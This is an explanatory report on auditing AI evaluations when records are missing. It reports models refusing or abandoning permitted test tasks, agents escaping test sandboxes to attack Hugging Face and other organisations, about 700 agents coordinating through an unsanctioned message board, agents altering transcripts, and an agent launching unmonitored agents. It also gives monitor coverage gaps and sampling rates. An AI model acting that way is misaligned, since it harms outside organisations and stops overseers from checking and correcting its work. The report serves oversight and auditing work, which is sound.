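UK AISI's study of its private cybersecurity problems shows how much information an auditor can lose when the transcripts are missing. The study tested nine models that two developers, A and B, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model worked on a Linux machine with five tools, which let it run Python code, run other commands, take compiled programs apart in two ways, and submit a "flag", the hidden text that proves it solved the problem. A run ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. The model could submit any number of flags. If it replied without using a tool, the harness prompted it to continue.

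The scores gave no sign of a fault. Newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

The researchers then read a sample of failed runs on ten problems, counted the messages and tool calls in all 6,390 runs, and searched some of the text with keywords and with another language model.

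B4, the model that did not engage with at least 30% of its attempts, called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. An auditor with only these counts would have had reason to question B4's behavior, but might have concluded that it was guessing one flag after another, when it was submitting refusals.

An auditor with only run lengths and scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem with B5, the newest model from the same developer. Its run lengths followed the same broad pattern as those of most other models, and its score of 55% was one of the two best. But 10% of its transcripts contained a stock refusal, and 31% contained a warning that it had violated the developer's usage policy, so the score may understate its skill.

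Other models made a serious attempt and then gave up, which the researchers call a soft refusal. A1, B2 and B3 stopped using their tools and wrote long messages, although no person was there to answer. On ten problems that no model solved, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the problem was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. This behavior is partly visible in the metadata, because B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions called for one in every message. But a model can also go several messages without a tool call while it thinks a problem through. The harness scored soft refusals as failures, just like runs in which the model kept working until it reached the limit.

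Reading the transcripts also had limits. To learn how many more problems B4 would have solved if it had tried, the researchers would have had to fix the refusals and rerun the tests. The language model searched only a subset of the runs, excluding hidden reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked its results. Keyword counts probably miss some refusals too. Dubois and colleagues searched similar cybersecurity transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and found that models refused in varied language and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

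It cost only about £30 to have the language model search 90 failed runs, ten from each model tested, for one kind of statement. The full set of searches cost about £300.

The refusal figures in UK AISI's shorter account of the study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, do not quite match those in the detailed study. The shorter account reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and that another triggered the policy detector in 30%. In the detailed study, both figures belong to B5 (with 31% for the detector), and B4 has a much higher refusal rate. Anyone with the transcripts could recount the refusals and correct the error. An auditor with only the two summaries could notice the conflict but could not resolve it with confidence.

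## How have investigators worked from incomplete records?

In the summer of 2026, three groups investigated what AI models had done during cybersecurity tests that turned into attacks on real systems. Most of the transcripts survived in two cases, Anthropic's search of its own evaluations and an outside investigation at OpenAI. These cases mainly test how well investigators can find and fill out the relevant records, and are weak evidence about how to work without transcripts. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, began without any transcripts, so its investigation is the closest to an audit from the remaining records.

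### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, to find out whether Anthropic's own models had done anything similar. The review covered 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, the reviewers had identified three incidents across six runs. In each, a misconfiguration had left a supposedly offline test connected to the internet, and Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems while looking for the hidden text it was meant to capture. The earliest incidents dated to April.

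The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and the search had missed these runs. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It became the earliest known incident, about three months before the first one the company had originally reported.

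Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and logs from training environments. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Closer study of the known runs, not the wider search, has since led Anthropic to change its interpretation of why the models acted as they did.

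### Why a search cannot certify its own coverage

The search reached 141,006 runs, but nobody could tell from that figure how many it should have reached. If an agent never opens one folder of transcripts, the search still finishes normally, no error message appears, and the folder's runs are left out of the count. A second search done the same way will probably miss the same folder.

The selection also depended on what people believed about the tests. Anthropic reviewed runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which tests had it. Claude's instructions said it was offline, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew otherwise. An auditor who excluded runs with a metadata field such as "internet access: none" could easily miss the ones that most needed checking. A firewall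 log would be a better basis for selecting runs because it records actual connections. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Investigators can test a search by checking whether it finds cases they already know about. The scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, but four are too few to establish much. A scan with only a 70% chance of detecting each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The known incidents may also have been unusually easy to find, since earlier searches had already found them.

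Another test compares two searches that work differently. Suppose a keyword search finds 80 relevant transcripts and a language model finds 60, with 48 in common. The keyword search found 80% of the language model's transcripts (48 of 60). If it also found 80% of all the relevant transcripts, there are about 100 in total. Together the searches found 92, which leaves about eight. But this estimate assumes that a transcript missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If neither search could open a certain folder, the estimate would leave out everything in it.

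Investigators could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag. This works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If they read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one. Among the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage did not flag, up to about 472,000 could still contain incidents, while the four known incidents involved only seven runs.

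All of these methods test how well a search performs on the archive it can reach. To check whether the archive is complete, investigators need a list of what it should contain from another source, such as the job scheduler, the provider's usage log or the partner that built the tests. Anthropic's preparations for METR probably provided a similar check by accident, because Anthropic was collecting a full set of transcripts for someone else rather than looking for incidents.

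The wider scan leaves the same question open. It covered "many" but not all of the evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and Anthropic does not say how many transcripts exist in total. A run could also have reached the internet without leaving a recognisable address in its transcript. Anthropic found no further serious incidents, which is good evidence about the transcripts it scanned but much weaker evidence about the rest.

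Anthropic also could not rely on victims to report whatever the search had missed. Of the three organisations in its original disclosure, it had reached two by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. Their logs may have recorded the intrusions, but the organisations had no reason to check them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic addresses part of this problem. It initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information. METR can therefore examine both the runs Anthropic selected and how it selected them.

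### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Each agent was a single run and was supposed to work alone. Some found they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, which OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used Artifactory this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

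Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset. They also spoke with nine of the company's researchers about the incident and the data.

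The researchers' record of the message board came from a copy of about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most were fragments of larger files, and after piecing them together, the researchers had just over 70,000 distinct messages and files. An auditor who counted each marked entry as a message would have overestimated the traffic by a factor of about 17. The researchers also worked with an OpenAI employee to check the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like intentional communication.

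The second dataset grew during the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, and they began with about 285 transcripts. They asked how OpenAI had chosen these and learned that it had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying how the attackers behaved, but they can't show what share of the agents attacked, because an agent that read about the attack and stayed out of it is less likely to be included.

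The researchers returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify how the data had come about and to run more experiments. They noted the remaining gaps in a second draft, and OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August to review a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI had searched for transcripts of any ExploitGym agent that mentioned the message board between 7 and 13 July, and found 1,196. Allowing for overlap between the sets, the researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total. They could now estimate that of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

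That percentage still applies only to agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The estimate of how often such an agent attacks an outside company therefore depends heavily on which denominator is used, and the transcripts cover only the agents that used the board.

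The additional visits also helped the researchers better understand records they already had. Messages on the board often included the word "PHASEONE", which the researchers first took to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. An investigator who had only the board's messages could easily have described an organised plan with phases that did not exist.

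### Dates, gaps and estimated coverage

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The transcripts supported the end date, as did Hugging Face's statement about when it cut off access. The researchers had no mandate to check the start date. Nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, so they had very little evidence about the first eleven days.

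Relevant activity also took place before and after this period. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May and obtaining internet access through it by 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage. After 13 July, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. An account that covers only the agreed dates may make the attack look more sudden and more contained than it was.

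Agents also communicated outside the main message board during this period. They had set up another board about five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services or Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board captured at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They scanned the transcripts and concluded that the outside services probably carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

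To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But some transcripts stopped early, and most lacked a small part of the agent's work, partly because the agents' test machines had been reset. The researchers therefore estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, a figure near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

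This is a good example of reconciliation because the messages and the transcripts came from different systems, so the researchers could test OpenAI's selection without trusting the search that produced it. However, the result only covers activity on the board. If an agent did something relevant but never posted there, the sample could not include it, and the search for mentions of the board would probably have missed it too.

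The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only an approximate start and end for each agent, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Their hour-by-hour account is therefore probably reliable about the general sequence, but less reliable about which of two closely spaced actions came first.

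Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators need logs that are protected from tampering as well as complete. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and warn that these readers were often unreliable. A large fraction of the attacking agents stopped around the start of 12 July, and the researchers say they don't know why.

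### Hugging Face's reconstruction

When Hugging Face first reported the attack, it had a log of commands but no transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell from these that an automated system had entered through a malicious dataset, taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines. The company could not tell which model was responsible, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the company knew the attack had come from a safety test.

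Matching credentials linked OpenAI's agents to an attack that Hugging Face had recorded. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems, and its investigation found Hugging Face credentials that agents had been using. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them on 20 July. According to the software developer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Before the match, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI had a record of its agents' activity but did not know all the damage they had done.

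Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July, with a detailed account of the methods and commands. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's summary of the evidence. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, covering the period from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. They relied on two types of record:

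- **The agents' logs from an outside machine.** The agents had taken over a machine that another company's customer was renting and had launched the attack from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face managed to retrieve some of the logs on it.
- **Hugging Face's platform logs.** These came mainly from the machines that process uploaded datasets and from the interface through which outside programs make requests. The investigators matched the agents' commands to these entries.

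Most of the detail about what the agents tried to do came from the outside machine, and investigators used the platform logs to check what happened when the agents' commands reached Hugging Face. Without the retrieved logs, the company would have had a much harder time distinguishing the steps of the attack from its normal traffic. The commands also contain far more information than a typical metadata log, so an auditor with only times, settings and token counts could probably learn less than this case suggests.

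The count of attacker actions may be incomplete. Hugging Face's first disclosure referred to the "full attacker action log", but its later summary covers only the actions it could recover from "some" of the agents' logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze, add up to the same number. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how many actions Hugging Face failed to recover. Comparing the recovered commands with those in OpenAI's transcripts would be a better test.

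The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, so some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. An investigator who stopped after the plain search might have left the other stolen credentials in use.

### What the command logs could not show

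After OpenAI and the outside researchers published their accounts, readers could see which conclusions from Hugging Face's records held up and which questions the records had left unanswered.

| Question | Hugging Face's answer | What the other accounts added |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the attack? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI linked it to its own evaluation on 20 July |
| Which model was it? | Unknown on 16 July | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wijk and colleagues |
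| How many agents took part? | No number in its summary, which refers to "the agent" | About 700 |
| When was the attack most intense? | 11 July, with 44% of the recovered actions | Activity on the message board also peaked on 11 July |
| What did the agents want? | Probably the solutions to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored |

The last row best illustrates what a transcript adds. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a similar test. It reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and presented this as an inference. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible,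 so they expected little help from a legitimate solution. An agent with either motive could have opened the same datasets.

Hugging Face also used metadata to estimate how much damage was possible. noze reports that the company examined network flow logs, which record how much data passed between which addresses but not the content, and ruled out bulk extraction from one of its databases. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that nothing left. A password is only a few dozen characters long and would not stand out in a record of traffic volumes. Hugging Face had stronger evidence for its published software, because it could compare each package's hash with the expected value, and the hashes matched.

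OpenAI later reported details that are missing from Hugging Face's summary, including that agents ran code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. But the two accounts are not fully independent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and Hugging Face cites OpenAI for how the agents escaped from their test environment. If the two companies' descriptions of the escape match, that is not independent confirmation. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

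Safeguards on AI models hindered investigators at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The researchers at OpenAI ran into similar filters until the company switched them off for the investigation. An auditor who expects to examine cybersecurity tests should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

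### A procedure for incomplete records

The three cases support a four-step procedure. An auditor can follow it whether most of the transcripts survive or none do, although the last step will be much longer if none do.

1. **Fix the population from an independent list.** Before searching, the auditor should write down which runs ought to exist, using a source that the search does not depend on, ideally a run register. The auditor should choose the dates and include a margin on each side, then extend the period if relevant activity continues at either edge. If the organisation has already selected some transcripts, the auditor needs the exact search terms, because these determine which percentages the set can support.

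2. **Reconcile the records in both directions.** Starting from messages and looking for the transcripts that produced them reveals missing transcripts. To find missing messages, the auditor has to start from the transcripts and look for the messages. If there are too many entries to check them all, a random sample can give an estimate with a margin of error. Where the times are approximate, the auditor should match entries by something more exact, such as a run identifier, a file name or the text of a command.

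3. **Seek the other party's records.** This may be a model provider, an evaluation partner or the owner of a system that the model contacted. The auditor can use the firewall log to draw up a list of whom to ask, since some of those affected will not have noticed anything. It helps to give them something specific to search for, such as a credential, an address or a narrow period of time. The first request should be to preserve the records, since they may expire while the two sides negotiate access. The auditor should also ask which parts of the other party's account came from the organisation under audit.

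4. **State the remaining gap.** The auditor should give separate figures for runs with no transcript and for runs whose transcripts are incomplete, as the researchers at OpenAI did. It is also important to name the places that nobody searched and the questions that the surviving records can't answer. For Anthropic's wider scan, such a statement would give the number of transcripts scanned, name the evaluations left out, and explain that nobody reviewed a transcript in which the first stage found no sign of internet access. If the auditor could not obtain an independent list of runs, the statement should say that the total is unknown. A figure like "90% complete" would then mean only 90% of the runs that somebody had already found.

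## How do gaps and selective recording distort a result?

If a tenth of an evaluation's records are missing, the result may barely change or the conclusion may reverse, depending mostly on why they are missing. A gap is an event that happened but has no entry in the log that should contain it. Gaps distort a result most when they come from selective recording, which means keeping or reporting some runs and not others in a way related to what happened in them. This can be unintentional. For example, if a harness tends to crash on long runs, and a model breaks the rules mostly in long runs, the surviving records will make the model look better behaved than it was.

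### One setting at Anthropic

A single setting kept alerts about hazardous biology out of Anthropic's logs for eleven months. The gap affected the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap on 14 August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the main figures.

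In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block any help with building a biological weapon. Traffic from the human feedback platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that should have raised an alert. By the time the gap closed in April 2026, roughly 50,000 people with this access had generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

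Normally, if a filter lets a dangerous answer through, a reviewer may still find the alert in the log. Here one flag controlled both blocking and logging, so they failed together. Anyone who searched for biology alerts from these platforms would have found none, and could easily have concluded that the contractors never asked about biology.

The text of the conversations survived, so Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Anthropic then set aside transcripts from known testing, including red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it.

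| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Sonnet 5 as high risk | 1,197 |
| Came from Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | −757 |
| Remaining | 440 |
| Came from deliberate red-teaming exercises | −378 |
| Left for staff to read | 62 |

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

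This is fairly strong evidence because the scan covered all the affected traffic. But its strength depends on how many hazardous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, which Anthropic could estimate by planting known examples among the transcripts. The model also read only what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

The decision to set aside the red-teaming transcripts is harder to defend. According to The Next Web, a footnote in the report concedes that before April 2026, somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of Anthropic's vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Their hazardous questions would have looked like part of the job. Such a person would therefore have been hardest to notice in the transcripts that Anthropic set aside, and staff read only 30 of the 378.

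In this case the metadata was missing and the transcripts made the repair possible, the reverse of an auditor's usual problem. If the platforms had deleted transcripts after 90 days, at most about 27% of the eleven months' conversations would have been left to scan in April 2026, assuming steady traffic. Anthropic would have had to guess about the other 97 million exchanges.

Metadata could have exposed the gap much earlier, although it wouldn't have shown what the contractors had asked. An auditor could have compared the number of exchanges on the platforms with the number of classifier results and found millions of exchanges with no results. This works only if the system records every check, including those that find nothing. If it records only alerts, an auditor can't tell a month in which the classifier found nothing from one in which it was off.

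The gap also affected a published conclusion. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company now rates the risk that its models posed at that time as low, up from very low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. Anthropic raised the rating even though a search found no clear misuse. It had learned that it could miss a large gap for eleven months, and it now believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

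### Traffic outside a monitor's scope

Many AI companies use monitors, usually other AI models, to read what their agents do and flag anything worrying. A monitor can't flag traffic it never receives. In October 2026, CNA reported METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from the agents OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

Anthropic's monitoring has also left out some employees. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an incident in which one of them gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent launched more unmonitored agents on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs running there, apparently by accident. If it had done something less disruptive, the company might not have noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*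 reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

In April 2026, an outside tip exposed another incident on the human feedback platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models for purposes outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks by then. In both incidents, the first sign of trouble came from a source other than the monitor, so an auditor should also look at complaints, outages and reports from outsiders.

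### Sampling

Companies often monitor only a sample of their traffic because having a model read everything would cost too much. thezvi quotes Anthropic's sampling rates for its internal traffic. One monitor covers 25% of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an action with real consequences. Another covers 5% of certain other responses that involve both extended reasoning and signs of tool use. Anthropic samples 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. It also samples 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently.

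A random sample is a sound way to estimate how often something happens, but the auditor has to know the rate for each part of the traffic. Suppose a monitor flags 30 exchanges in a 25% sample of coding work and three in a 0.2% sample of everything else. Someone who simply counted the entries would report 33 cases, 91% of them in coding. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives a very different picture:

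- coding: 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 cases
- everything else: 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 cases

The estimated total is 1,620, and 93% of the cases are outside coding. The second figure is also very uncertain because it depends on only three observations. The true number could plausibly be from about 300 to 4,400.

Sampling can easily miss a single serious event. If an agent attacks an outside company once, a 0.2% sample has a one-in-500 chance of including that exchange.

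### Crashes and reruns

Some harnesses write a result only when a run finishes, so a run that crashes leaves no result. This distorts the score if crashes are more common on some tasks than others. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at short tasks and 50 at long ones, and would pass 40 of the short attempts and 10 of the long ones, for an overall rate of 50%. The harness crashes during 20 of the long attempts, regardless of how well the model is doing, and the model passes six of the remaining 30. The log then contains 46 passes in 80 finished runs, or 57.5%, which is too high because all the missing runs were on the harder tasks.

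Counting every crash as a failure would give 46%, which is too low. A better estimate would come from rerunning the crashed attempts, or from calculating the pass rate separately for short and long tasks and giving each its original weight. Both methods require a record of the crashed runs, which appear in a run register as launches with no end time.

Reruns can also distort a result if the evaluator decides which tasks to rerun based on the first results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, and the evaluator gives it a second attempt whenever it fails. If the log keeps only the latest result for each task, the model will appear to pass 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). The evaluator may have had a good reason for the reruns, such as a provider outage that spoiled some of the first attempts, but some of the spoiled attempts would probably be passes, and the evaluator should have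 rerun those too.

Reruns are harder to find when they have new names. An engineer might launch "cyber-test", dislike the result, and launch the same test again as "cyber-test-final". An auditor who searched for the second name would find one complete evaluation and no sign of an earlier attempt. Grouping register entries by model version, task set and harness version is safer than relying on names, because those are harder to change without changing the test.

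### How far can missing runs move a rate?

In the earlier example, 800 transcripts survive from 1,000 runs. If 40 of the 800 show the model breaking the rules of the test, the observed rate is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. How far could the true rate for all 1,000 runs be from 5%?

An auditor who assumes nothing about the 200 missing transcripts can still calculate limits on the true rate of rule-breaking. If none of those runs involved rule-breaking, the rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. If all of them did, it is (40 + 200) ÷ 1,000, or 24%. Statisticians often call these limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The distance between them always equals the share of runs with missing transcripts, here 20 percentage points. The limits would be just as far apart in a larger test with the same share missing, such as a million runs with 200,000 missing transcripts.

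These limits are reliable but often too wide to be useful. To narrow them, the auditor has to make an assumption about how the loss happened. Suppose rule-breaking runs were three times as likely as the others to lose their transcripts, perhaps because they ran longer and produced larger files. Let *r* be the number of rule-breaking runs among all 1,000, and let *q* be the probability that an ordinary run lost its transcript. For a rule-breaking run, the probability is 3*q*. The surviving transcripts then give two equations:

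- rule-breaking runs that survive: *r*(1 − 3*q*) = 40
- ordinary runs that survive: (1,000 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 760

The losses must also add up to 200, so 3*qr* + *q*(1,000 − *r*) = 200, which gives *q* = 200 ÷ (1,000 + 2*r*). Putting this into the first equation and simplifying gives *r*² + 160*r* − 20,000 = 0. The positive solution is *r* ≈ 82, so the true rate is about 8.2%. About 17% of ordinary runs and about 52% of rule-breaking runs lost their transcripts.

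The same calculation works for other assumptions:

| How likely a rule-breaking run was to lose its transcript, compared with an ordinary run | True rate of rule-breaking | Rule-breaking runs among the 200 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 4.5% | 5 |
| Equally likely | 5.0% | 10 |
| Twice as likely | 6.4% | 24 |
| 3 times | 8.2% | 42 |
| 5 times | 12.2% | 82 |
| 10 times | 17.6% | 136 |

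An auditor can't tell from the 800 surviving transcripts which row is correct, because every row fits them equally well. But the auditor can calculate how strong the connection between rule-breaking and missing transcripts would have to be to change a decision. For example, the developer may have promised not to release a model that breaks the rules in more than 10% of runs. At exactly 10%, 60 of the 100 rule-breaking runs and 140 of the 900 ordinary runs would have lost their transcripts. The loss rates would be 60% and 15.6%, so rule-breaking runs would have to be about 3.9 times as likely to lose their transcripts. The auditor can then look for anything that could have had so large an effect. An operator who deleted embarrassing transcripts easily could have, but a disk failure on one machine probably could not, unless that machine handled the riskiest tasks.

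### Random and non-random losses

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced terms that help distinguish these situations. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a record does not depend on anything about the run. If a script deleted every fifth transcript from a shuffled list, the remaining 800 would be a fair sample and 5% would be a good estimate.

Data are "missing at random" if the chance of loss depends only on things the auditor can still see, such as the type of task. The name is confusing, because the losses can follow a strong pattern. For example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 runs were cybersecurity tasks and the other 600 were ordinary programming tasks, and that the cybersecurity runs lost far more of their transcripts:

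| Type of task | Runs | Surviving transcripts | Rule-breaking among survivors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 400 | 240 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Programming | 600 | 560 | 10 | 1.8% |

If runs that broke rules were as likely to lose their transcripts as other runs of the same task type, the auditor can apply each type's rate of rule-breaking to all its runs. This gives 50 rule-breaking runs in cybersecurity and about 11 in programming, or 6.1% overall. The uncorrected 5% was too low because the riskier tasks had lost more of their transcripts. Besides the surviving transcripts, the correction needs only a metadata log that gives the task type of every run.

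Data are missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the missing content even after the auditor accounts for everything visible. Anthropic's setting is an extreme example, because it stopped the system from logging precisely the conversations that the classifiers should have flagged. Weighting could not have corrected this, since the affected traffic left no alerts to weight. AI agents can also cause such losses. In the investigation at OpenAI, agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and an agent that has broken a rule may have more reason than others to do so.

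An auditor can never prove from the surviving data alone that the losses were random, but other records may make it more or less likely. In the example of 1,000 runs, the deletion log showed that 150 of the missing transcripts were deleted under a 90-day retention rule, regardless of their content, and left the other 50 unexplained. If the older runs were otherwise like the newer ones, about 5% of those 150 runs, or seven or eight, involved rule-breaking. The auditor then needs to consider the extremes, that none or all of the runs broke the rules, only for the other 50. This narrows the possible range for the true rate from 4–24% to about 4.8–9.8%.

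This result assumes that the older runs were similar to the newer ones, and a strict age limit leaves no older transcripts to check. The assumption is reasonable if the metadata shows about the same pass rates, token counts and tool calls before and after the cut-off, and the evaluator used the same model and harness throughout. If the evaluator fixed a security hole in the test during that period, the older runs may well have involved more cheating, and the auditor should return to the wider range.

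### When a search finds nothing

If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and none shows an attack on a system outside the test, the true rate of attacks may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed them by chance. If the rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent runs contain no attack is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

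If *n* random checks find no cases, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, a hundred clean transcripts put the rate below about 3%. The rule assumes that the reader recognises every case. If a reader catches only 60% of attacks, 300 clean transcripts count as about 180, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%.

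The limit applies only to the runs from which the auditor drew the sample. If the 300 came from the 800 surviving transcripts, the auditor has learned that fewer than about 1% of those 800 runs involved an attack. The 200 runs without transcripts could not have been selected. If every one of them involved an attack, the rate for all 1,000 runs could be almost 21%, and reading more of the surviving transcripts would not rule this out.

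The rule of three also helps in judging Anthropic's check of its red-teaming transcripts. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no clear misuse, so the rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the share that contain it. The exact limit is slightly lower because the sample was a sizeable part of the whole, but about 9%, or 34 transcripts, could still contain misuse. To bring the limit below 1%, staff would have had to read most of the 378, which would not have taken very long.

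Lawmakers have raised the same issue about Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity evaluations, which missed some runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. The letter also asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones, which Anthropic can't answer without establishing what those runs covered.

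### Reporting the best of many attempts

An evaluator can also distort a result without losing any data, by repeating a test and publishing the best score. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 62% and each evaluation consists of 600 independent runs. The score will vary by chance between evaluations, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points (√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.02). Most scores will be between 58% and 66%.

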